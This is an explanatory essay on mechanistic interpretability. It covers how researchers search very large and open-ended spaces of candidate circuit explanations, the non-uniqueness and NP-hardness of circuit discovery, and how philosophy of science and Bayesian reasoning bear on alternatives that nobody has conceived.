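# Searching large, unlisted hypothesis spaces in mechanistic interpretability

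## What a mechanistic explanation is, and why the candidates cannot be listed

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. An automated training process sets the numbers that govern these operations, which are called parameters. Developers design this process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Researchers can inspect every parameter of the finished network, but training does not produce an explanation of what the parameters do.

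Researchers try to write that account by reverse engineering the network. They take it apart, propose a role for each part, and check each proposal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which examines only the network's inputs and outputs. Early work dealt mostly with image classifiers, and the methods spread to language models in the early 2020s.

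A candidate explanation, or hypothesis, is a proposal about how a network produces some behaviour. The hypothesis space is the set of all candidates that could be true of that behaviour. It is usually far too large to list, and some candidates may use concepts that nobody has formed yet.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which one layer after another reads and adds to. Any intermediate number or list of numbers in this process is an activation. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the work of layer $\ell$ as

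$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions: it gives every earlier position a weight (it "attends" to the positions with high weights) and copies over a transformed version of what it finds there. The MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. At the end the network turns the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

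Each component adds its output to a shared stream, so a researcher can intervene by removing that output or replacing it. The researcher runs the network on a prompt, overwrites an activation partway through, lets the later layers compute as usual, and sees whether the answer changes. The new value may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a run on a different prompt, which is called activation patching. The choice can affect the results. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports noisy results from zeros, perhaps because later components rely on the average value being present, and uses averages instead.

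Heads and MLP layers are components of the network, while a feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers now mostly look for features as directions in the space of activations, meaning particular weighted combinations of neurons, rather than as single neurons. A network can be drawn as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is the part of that graph that carries out a given behaviour.

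### A "what" and a "where"

A mechanistic explanation has two halves. One is an algorithm, the "what". The other is that algorithm's place in the network, the "where".

Wang and colleagues supplied both for a small piece of grammar in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The "what" they proposed has three steps: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, output the name that is left. The "where" is a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, three of which do most of the work:

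- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads act at the last word. They pick up that signal and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

An explanation can describe the algorithm without identifying the parts that run it, or the reverse. "It outputs the name that occurs only once" describes an algorithm but doesn't specify which parts run it. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built a program, ACDC, that finds the connections in a circuit, but the researcher still has to work out what each node does. Even the full account of the name task is incomplete about which parts do what. Wang and colleagues did not trace the role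 of the MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first.

The "what" is also easy to get slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the task in two ways: drop the duplicated name, or pick the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The two rules always agree on their sentences, so we can't tell the rules apart from those outputs alone. But they are different algorithms, because when both names occur twice in a sentence, the first rule has no name left to output and the second still gives an answer.

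*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines explanation more strictly, with four conditions. An explanation must be model-level (about the network itself, not the larger system around it), ontic (made up of real entities), causal-mechanistic (describing the process from end to end) and falsifiable. The second and third conditions are close to the "where" and the "what". Falsifiability is a useful addition because almost no experiment can refute a loosely worded "what", such as "these heads handle names".

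### Why mature fields can test one theory against another

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, March 2024) argues that the textbook picture of science, in which a researcher tests one hypothesis against another, suits only some fields. Its example of such a field is gravitational physics, where an experiment on gravitational waves might test general relativity against a rival, Chern-Simons gravity. This makes sense because few theories are plausible and most of the probability rests on the ones being tested. With only two theories to compare, it is often fairly easy to find and measure a single quantity for which they predict different values.

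Their other example is a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain where the Sun gets its energy. Whatever list that physicist drew up, nuclear physics would not have been on it. A careful experiment to decide between, say, chemical burning and heat from slow contraction would have picked a winner, and the winner would have been wrong. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is in this position. Its first job is to find out which hypotheses it should be considering, and a single number, however precise, gives little help with that. (They conclude that rich qualitative observation deserves more weight than it usually gets.)

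Lee Sharkey disputes part of the diagnosis in a 2025 post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He argues that the field has always had settled concepts, which it inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks. These concepts are that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, and that researchers can learn what a part does by disabling it. But he also thinks the field has entered a crisis, and he puts the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature first among its unsolved problems.

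The dispute matters less than it seems to for someone listing candidates. Researchers who inherit a paradigm know what kind of thing to look for, but they still don't know which algorithm a given network has learned. The example of the Sun also slightly weakens both sides' arguments, because nineteenth-century physics had settled concepts, such as those of mechanics and thermodynamics, and its list of explanations still lacked the right one.

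The comparison with the Sun conflates three ways a list of candidates can fail. The list may be finite but too long to go through, a rule may generate its entries without end, or the words needed to write down the right entry may not exist. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

### A finite list that is too long

The list of candidates for the "where" half of an explanation is too long to test one by one. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If a circuit is some subset of them, there are $2^{144}$ possible circuits, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years. Even if we knew in advance that the circuit had 26 heads, there would be about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose them.

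And heads are a coarse unit. Wang and colleagues counted the same head at different token positions as separate nodes, which gives 2,016 nodes for a 14-token prompt. Conmy and colleagues worked with edges, and their graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) notes that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, and for CodeLlama-13B, which is over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small, it comes to 3.88 million.

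| Unit | How many | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ |
| Heads at each position of a 14-token prompt | 2,016 | about $10^{607}$ |
| Edges in GPT-2 small | about 32,000 | about $10^{9,633}$ |
| Edges in CodeLlama-13B | 3.88 million | about $10^{1,168,000}$ |

Researchers can test every candidate only when the network is tiny. For larger networks they need a shortcut such as ACDC, which tests the edges one at a time, starting from the output, and permanently deletes an edge if the model's predictions barely change without it. This takes on the order of 32,000 tests instead of $2^{32,000}$. On one task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. However, the outcome of each test depends on which edges remain at that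 point, and in one experiment, changing the order of the tests changed the final result.

A search through a very long list can still be easy if the problem has structure that lets one skip most of the list. There are $144!$ ways to order 144 numbers, far more than $2^{144}$, yet any laptop sorts them instantly. For circuit search, one theoretical result is discouraging. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuit search in multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units, and proves that many versions of the problem are NP-hard. This means that no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The problem remains hard when restricted to shallow networks, and many versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

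These are worst-case results, and real networks may be easier to analyse. Some weaker versions of the problem are also tractable. For example, one can efficiently find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, though other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous. This circuit may not be the smallest, but it gives an engineer a neuron to remove in order to disrupt the behaviour.

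### A list with no end

The "what" poses a different kind of problem. An algorithm is in effect a program, and a programming language has a grammar made up of a few primitive operations and some rules for combining them. These rules set no limit on how long a program can be.

Cognitive scientists have worked with spaces like this. The learner in *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) builds its hypotheses from a handful of operations, such as joining two elements, taking the first element of a pair, flipping a coin, or branching on a condition. The paper compares this space to Borges's Library of Babel, in which the operations are the letters, each composition is a book, and the learner searches for the book that best fits the data. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023), the hypotheses are programs that draw figures, and the grammar again specifies infinitely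 many.

An endless list is in one respect better behaved than it sounds. Any particular program turns up after finitely many steps if one lists them in order of length. One can also give each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, typically higher for simpler programs, and rank those one has generated by how well they account for the data $X$:

$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(h)\,P(X \mid h).$$

So a researcher can search such a space by sampling from it, but can never finish searching it. There is always a longer program that agrees with the current favourite on every input tried so far and differs from it on some other input. The two rules for the name task differ in this way.

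*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) expresses hypotheses in a mixture of code and natural language, which can capture vaguer and higher-level ideas than code alone. It still assumes that each hypothesis can at least be defined in clear English. That assumption is mild for many questions, but it may be false for the inside of a neural network.

### Concepts that do not exist yet

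Most people who thought about how a small transformer might do modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2) would have guessed something like ordinary addition with carrying. A network trained on the task instead learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this only in retrospect. People often cite the case, fairly, as a warning about alien mechanisms, but Fourier analysis is about two hundred years old. The right explanation could have been stated in existing mathematics, and it was missing from people's lists because they had not thought of it.

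A harder case would be an explanation whose key concept has no name in any human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that we should expect such concepts and will have to coin new words for them. Their argument assumes that humans and machines have different concepts, but their demonstrations do not establish this. They created one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied, and people could already talk about both length and variety.

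Indirect evidence is somewhat better. Some networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which humans cannot do, and Sharkey and colleagues take this as a clear sign that the networks represent something people do not. Barez and colleagues define a concept in a way that does not require a natural human description, and add that concepts without one remain underexplored. A clear example seems hard to produce, because anyone able to describe the concept would by then have it. Nobody knows how common such concepts are.

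Even the finite list has this problem, because counting $2^{144}$ subsets means treating attention heads as the right units. Sharkey and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they are. A single head, like a single neuron, often does several unrelated jobs, and some representations seem to be spread over more than one layer. Researchers have no settled way to divide a network into parts. If the true units are something else, the correct circuit is not among those subsets, and even a perfect search of them would return an incorrect circuit.

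### The order of work

Faster computers help when the list of candidate explanations is too long, and a good prior helps when it is endless, but neither supplies a missing concept. Finding one requires looking at the network without yet knowing what to look for, so it makes sense to begin the search with exploration. The next step is localisation, which means finding the components that matter for the behaviour and cuts an astronomical number of places to look down to a few dozen. It is practical to generate candidate algorithms only after this step. Researchers then test the candidates by intervening on the network, and finally check that the surviving explanation is real and holds beyond the examples that suggested it.

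Wang and colleagues worked in roughly this way on the name task. They first measured which heads directly affected the output and found only a few, which attended mostly to the correct name. They hypothesized that these heads copy whatever they attend to, and tested this with a separate experiment. In more than 95% of cases, each of the three heads would push the name it attended to into the top five predictions, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Along the way, they found heads that take over the copying only after a researcher has disabled the usual ones, and others that push against the correct answer. Probably no one would have listed either kind beforehand.

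When a description fails its test, Sharkey and colleagues advise returning to an earlier stage to improve either the description or the underlying division of the network into parts.

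## What turns up when every candidate is listed: very small networks

The advice to go back a stage when a description fails its test relies on wrong descriptions failing. Checking this requires listing every candidate and counting how many pass. This can't be done for GPT-2 small, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did it for networks with a handful of neurons in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if exactly one candidate meets the criteria in use, which almost never happened in their networks.

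### An exclusive-or network, searched completely

The network in the main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It is a multi-layer perceptron with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The "what" of an explanation is a combination of logic gates that yields XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both". The "where" is the assignment of those gates to neurons.

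Researchers can look for a circuit and then interpret it, or start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues did both exhaustively.

To search by circuit, they ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and called a circuit perfect if it got every validation example right. They then searched each perfect circuit layer by layer for logic gates that fit each neuron. A gate fits if some threshold splits the neuron's activations as the gate's truth table requires, given the gates already assigned to its input neurons. Where several gates fitted, each led to a separate interpretation. They ignored mere swaps of 0 and 1 and considered only gates that sit in a single neuron, so the count is, if anything, too low.

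To search by algorithm, they listed all 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT, up to a nesting depth of three. For a given formula, they tried every way of assigning its intermediate gates to groups of neurons. They tested each assignment, or mapping, with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. A mapping is perfect if the output always changes as the formula predicts. They counted only "minimal" perfect mappings, which excludes nested versions of the same mapping.

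The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The search by algorithm covered only two formulas on this network and still found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

A second XOR network of the same shape, for which the paper prints examples, helps explain how one circuit can have hundreds of interpretations. The network has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and one of its sparser circuits has 24. A neuron in that circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. If we set the threshold between "off" and "on" low, the neuron computes "not both". If we set it high, the neuron computes "neither". A neighbouring neuron has the same three levels. In 12 of the 24 interpretations, the first neuron computes "not both" and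 its neighbour computes "neither". In the other 12, the roles are reversed. Either way, the circuit computes XOR, which is true exactly when "not both" is true and "neither" is false.

Some of these explanations differ only slightly. In the same network, 4 of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in all. One formula amounts to "not both, and at least one". Another amounts to "not (both or neither)", which is the same statement with the negations moved around. Its mappings also use the same pairs of neurons. The other two formulas add a redundant step. Most people would call all four the same algorithm. Even then, the tests can't determine where the network computes it, because two different neurons are equally good candidates for computing "at least one". So 45,543 is the number of explanations that the criteria fail to separate, and many of them may not be very different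 ideas.

### Wider layers, more tasks and a digit classifier

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on many networks trained on various logic gates, with hidden layers 2 to 5 neurons wide. Over that range, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search by circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search by algorithm. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the number of circuits grows so rapidly with width that the team tested only those that omit more than 30% of the network's components.

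In networks of width 3, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates the network had to learn rose from one to four, then showed no significant change up to six. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same parts for many tasks, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the number would keep falling to one.

More careful training helped less. Training to a very low error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit became more ambiguous, and total interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate without any training also had multiple explanations, so a set of gates that fits the activations is weak evidence that training put those gates there.

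For a less artificial case, the team trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't enumerate its circuits, so they separated the last few layers, which have the same shape as a small network with three inputs, and fed them the values that the earlier layers produce. These last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers, and at least one such circuit exists because the complete earlier layers count as one. The full network therefore has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

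### Why the smallest circuit does not settle it

Choosing the simplest explanation by sparsity did not single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more node. Sparsity ranks only circuits, not their interpretations, so a uniquely smallest circuit could still have 24 interpretations.

"Smallest" is also ambiguous. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose main aim is circuit search with provable guarantees, distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example has six components, whose outputs the network combines by XOR (written $\oplus$):

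$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

Equal values cancel under XOR, so the whole network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
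| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

Removing any single component from the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $\{v_1\}$, which still works by copying $x_2$. Nothing can be removed from $\{v_2, v_4\}$, but it reaches $x_2$ by a different calculation. A rule that favours small circuits picks $\{v_1\}$. However, the full network runs all six components on every input, and nothing about it makes the copying more real than the other calculation. Preferring the smaller circuit is a choice about how to describe the network, and it may be a good one for someone who only wants to predict or control the output.

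### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. Work from 2026 suggests that at least part of the problem remains.

It is still possible to test every candidate in a large network if the search is limited to a small enough piece. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets, in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions take two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Overwriting the 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone usually made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". Among the questions where this worked, 3 of 10 in one model,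 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each flip the answer. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results. Flipping one answer is also a much weaker requirement than reproducing a behaviour.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the task with John and Mary, and penalized reusing edges from circuits already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. Across 20 runs, 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

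These numbers depend heavily on what counts as success. With one search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the name right with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair shared 6% of their combined edges under the loose requirement and 34% under the strict one. Stricter criteria seem to reduce the number of circuits that qualify, but not to one. Most of their results also come from setting the removed edges to zero, which Wang and colleagues had found noisy on the same task.

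It is also unclear how many mechanisms the different circuits implement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models, all for the same copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the team trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. They conclude that a discovery algorithm samples one subgraph from a family of interchangeable ones.

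So the "where" is often not unique in language models either. Whether the "what" is equally non-unique is still unknown, because none of these three works lists the possible interpretations of a circuit the way Méloux and colleagues did.

### How hard the search is in general

Listing every circuit works for a dozen neurons. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether any cleverer method could work for large networks. Their basic problem takes a multi-layer perceptron $M$, an input $x$ and a whole number $u$, and asks for a sufficient circuit, meaning one that gives the network's output when run alone:

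$$\text{find } C \subseteq M \text{ with } |C| \le u \text{ and } C(x) = M(x), \text{ or report that none exists.}$$

The size $|C|$ is the number of neurons in the circuit. This is the local version of the problem, for one input. In the global version, the circuit must agree with the network on every possible input.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning at most about $n^c$ steps for an input of size $n$ and a fixed $c$. This problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, which almost everyone believes is impossible. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it.

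The translation starts from the question of whether a given group contains $k$ people who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues turn any such question into a four-layer network with one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. A pair's neuron switches on only if the neurons for both its people are in the circuit. The output switches on only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons are on, which is the number of pairs among $k$ people. A circuit of at most $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ neurons can keep the output on exactly when the group contains $k$ people who all know each other. For $k = 3$, the limit is eight neurons: three for people, three for pairs, the input and the output. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore be a fast way to answer the original question, which is NP-hard.

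Some NP-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that they become manageable when a particular quantity $k$ stays small. Their running time is $f(k) \cdot n^c$, so the explosive part depends only on $k$. Circuit search is fixed-parameter intractable for most natural quantities. It stays hard even for shallow networks with small weights, because the acquaintance network has four layers, one input and connection weights of 0 or 1 however large the group is. Circuit search does become manageable when the total number of neurons $N$ is small, because one can then try all $2^N$ circuits, as Méloux and colleagues did.

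One might settle for an approximate answer. But the problem is also inapproximable, in several senses. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest size as one likes. Nor does it help to allow an algorithm that errs on only a few inputs, or with only a small probability. (All these results rest on standard conjectures, like the one behind NP-hardness.)

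Adolfi and colleagues went through many such questions. For a single input, the main results are these:

| Question about a multi-layer perceptron | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which $u$ or fewer neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-hard |
| Which $u$ or fewer neurons change the output when removed? | NP-hard |
| Which few neurons, when patched, carry over another input's output? | NP-hard |
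| Which few neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | At least as hard (#P-complete) |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Polynomial time |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains a known breaking point? | Polynomial time |

The row on counting matters for identifiability. Researchers have no efficient general method even for finding out how far from unique an explanation is.

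The global version of the first question is harder still, because checking even one candidate means checking all possible inputs. Researchers can at least translate the local version into a logic problem that existing solvers often handle well in practice. The global version has no such efficient translation if the usual conjectures hold. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail elsewhere.

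### Quasi-minimal circuits

The tractable question in the last row of the table asks for a quasi-minimal circuit, the weakest of the four grades above. The algorithm is simple:

1. Put the neurons in any order and imagine deleting them one at a time. This gives a sequence of circuits, from the full network, which produces the right output, to an empty one, which doesn't.
2. Test the circuit halfway along. If it still works, continue with the later half of the sequence, and otherwise with the earlier half.
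3. Stop at two neighbouring circuits of which one works and the next fails. Return the working circuit, and the neuron whose deletion broke it.

This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. For a greedy search that guarantees local minimality, the number of tests may grow with the square of the network's size, according to Hadad and colleagues.

A different deletion order can return a different circuit with a different breaking point, and the guarantee holds only when the circuit runs alone. In the full network, other neurons may compensate for a deleted one, as the backup heads do in the name task. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC is good at finding circuits of roughly this kind. That would explain why its circuits are useful but often contain superfluous parts and vary with the settings.

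### What a worst-case result implies for trained networks

A hardness proof rules out a method that quickly finds the smallest sufficient circuit in every network. Anyone who proposes a fast method must therefore be relying on some restriction and should state it. Trained networks may still be easier to search, since the acquaintance network was built only to be difficult. Because the proofs treat single neurons as the units, they are relevant to transformers mainly when researchers search the MLP layers neuron by neuron.

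Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks have structure that makes search easy, because current search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. These results are some evidence for their view, but may reflect the methods as much as the networks. They also discuss redundancy, a kind of structure that would help. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a rough search will easily find one, but each of the others is then a possible rival explanation. The many low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 are consistent with this kind of redundancy. A researcher whose search succeeds quickly therefore has some reason to run it again, with a penalty on the parts already found, before calling the result the circuit for the task.

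## Weighing evidence when most alternatives are unknown

An explanation that holds up after a second search has still been shown to be better only than the alternatives the researcher listed and those the search program could find. How strongly this supports the explanation depends on what the list leaves out. The best-known advice on testing hypotheses assumes that it leaves out nothing important.

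### Several hypotheses and a crucial experiment

The advice goes back to the American geologist Chamberlin, who describes in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890) how a hasty explanation becomes a "ruling theory". Its author grows fond of it, notices the facts that suit it and neglects the rest, until the theory seems overwhelmingly established. Treating the explanation as a working hypothesis helps, but people grow fond of those too. Chamberlin's remedy is to "bring up into view every rational explanation", develop each one and have no favourite.

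Chamberlin's example is the basins of the Great Lakes. Some geologists attributed them to old river valleys with blocked outlets, others to digging by glaciers, and others to sagging of the earth's crust. He thought that all three had contributed and that the question was how much each had done. A geologist with only one of these hypotheses would have found good evidence for it and stopped looking.

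Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Devise several alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment, in which each possible outcome would exclude at least one of them.
3. Carry it out carefully enough to get a clean result.
4. Divide the surviving hypotheses into finer ones and start again.

One of his examples is the ring of carbon atoms in benzene. If the bonds in the ring alternate between two kinds, chemists who replace two of its hydrogen atoms should find five different compounds. If the bonds are all alike, they should find three. They found three. Platt, a biophysicist, credited this style of reasoning with the rapid progress of molecular biology and particle physics. *Strong Inference* influenced fields from ecology to psychology, but critics accused Platt of idealising the fields he held up as models, according to *Strong Inference: rationale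 or inspiration?*

### What the procedure presupposes

Excluding one hypothesis supports another only if the list of hypotheses is complete or nearly complete. Platt quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference of biologists in 1958 that if they stopped to think about how proteins could be synthesized, they would find "only about 5 different ways, not 50". Four exclusions are enough to settle a question with five possible answers, but they barely narrow a search over $2^{144}$ possible circuits.

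In some of Platt's examples, the answers cover every logical possibility. When a cell divides, the two strands of its DNA either separate or stay together, so ruling out one answer establishes the other. Competing theories seldom cover every possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem on the contest between the particle and wave theories of light. Duhem asked whether light was forbidden "to be anything else at all".

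The question "Does disabling this head change the model's answer?" has two possible answers, and an experiment can settle it. Once it is settled, it is easy to treat an answer to "What does this head compute?" as equally firm, even though that question has no list of possible answers.

Chamberlin's version has the same difficulty in a more practical form. A critic quoted in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses: Is It A Chimera?* complains, a little unfairly, that it requires scientists to test every possible answer, which no laboratory has the resources to do. Chamberlin asked only for the rational ones, but a researcher still can't develop an explanation that has never occurred to anyone.

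### Alternatives nobody has conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made this last point into an argument from history. His claim concerns the evidence that scientists have at a given moment. He does not claim that every theory has a rival that no possible evidence could distinguish from it, and he thinks nobody has shown that. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets out his claim roughly as follows.

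Mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to today's theories. At each stage, the evidence that supported the accepted theory also supported the later ones, which scientists had not yet thought of. Stanford argues that this happened repeatedly in virtually every field, so we should expect our own best theories to have equally well-supported rivals that nobody has conceived. New evidence may eventually decide between a theory and one such rival, but by then there are probably others. He accepts that ruling out alternatives works well enough in everyday life, where people can usually think of all the relevant possibilities.

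Many philosophers find the mere possibility of a rival explanation unpersuasive. In reply to an older argument about rivals that no evidence could distinguish, Philip Kitcher wrote "give us a rival explanation" and promised to consider whether it was serious. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* adds that it is unclear which parts of science Stanford's argument covers.

The problem does seem to apply to interpretability. Kitcher's demand for actual rivals is easy to meet for very small networks, since Méloux and colleagues produced tens of thousands of explanations for a single one. For modular addition, most people had not considered the mechanism that the network learned. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a structural feature of reasoning from finite evidence, not as a failure of method.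 Interpretability researchers do have an advantage over physicists of the past, because they can run almost any experiment they like on a network, cheaply and many times over. That should help them decide sooner between explanations that fit the existing evidence equally well, provided somebody thinks of the rival.

### A worked example

Probability theory can show how much the missing alternatives matter. Suppose a researcher has two explanations, A and B, of what some attention heads compute, and gives each a prior probability of 0.05. The other 0.90 goes to the catch-all, the hypothesis that neither is right. An experiment then produces data $E$ that have probability 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B. Write $c$ for the probability of the same data under the catch-all. Bayes's theorem gives

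$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.90\,c} = \frac{0.04}{0.045 + 0.90\,c}.$$

| Probability of the data under the catch-all | A afterwards | B afterwards | Catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| No catch-all (A and B at even odds) | 0.89 | 0.11 | none |

A is eight times as likely as B in every row, so a researcher who considers only those two will be 89% sure of A, whichever row is correct. In the first row, the experiment has barely changed the probability of A. A becomes more likely than not only if $c$ is below about 0.04.

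Unfortunately, nobody can calculate $c$. It is an average over all the explanations that nobody has formulated, each weighted by its plausibility:

$$c = \sum_i P(E \mid T_i)\,P(T_i \mid \text{catch-all}).$$

The catch-all's prior of 0.90 is also a guess. If it were 0.50, with A and B at 0.25 each, A's posterior in the second row would be 0.73 instead of 0.30. The posteriors are therefore not measurements, but the table is useful for comparing experiments because it shows which features of an experiment make a large difference.

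Ignoring the catch-all is not always safe, even when it is very improbable. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) gives an example with an urn of $10^{15}$ balls. According to the leading theory, which has a prior of about one half, one ball is labeled "Z" and the rest are labeled "A". Other theories replace "A" with other letters but keep the single "Z". One very unlikely theory, with a prior of about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, puts "Z" on every ball. If someone draws a "Z", the leading theory's probability should fall to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ (the paper prints a figure ten times higher, which is an arithmetic slip). A calculation that omits the unlikely theory leaves the probability at about one half.

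Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can ignore unknown theories only if one is certain that none of them makes the data very probable, or if at least one known theory makes the data reasonably probable. The example with A and B meets the second condition, since A gives the data a probability of 0.8, but the catch-all still dominates two of the three rows. Meeting the condition isn't enough here because it relies on the unknown theories having a tiny combined prior, and theirs is 0.90.

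### Tests with surprising predictions

The most valuable test of an explanation is one whose predicted result would be surprising under nearly any other explanation. This differs from Platt's advice, because an experiment that separates A from B well may correspond to either the first or the third row of the table, depending only on $c$.

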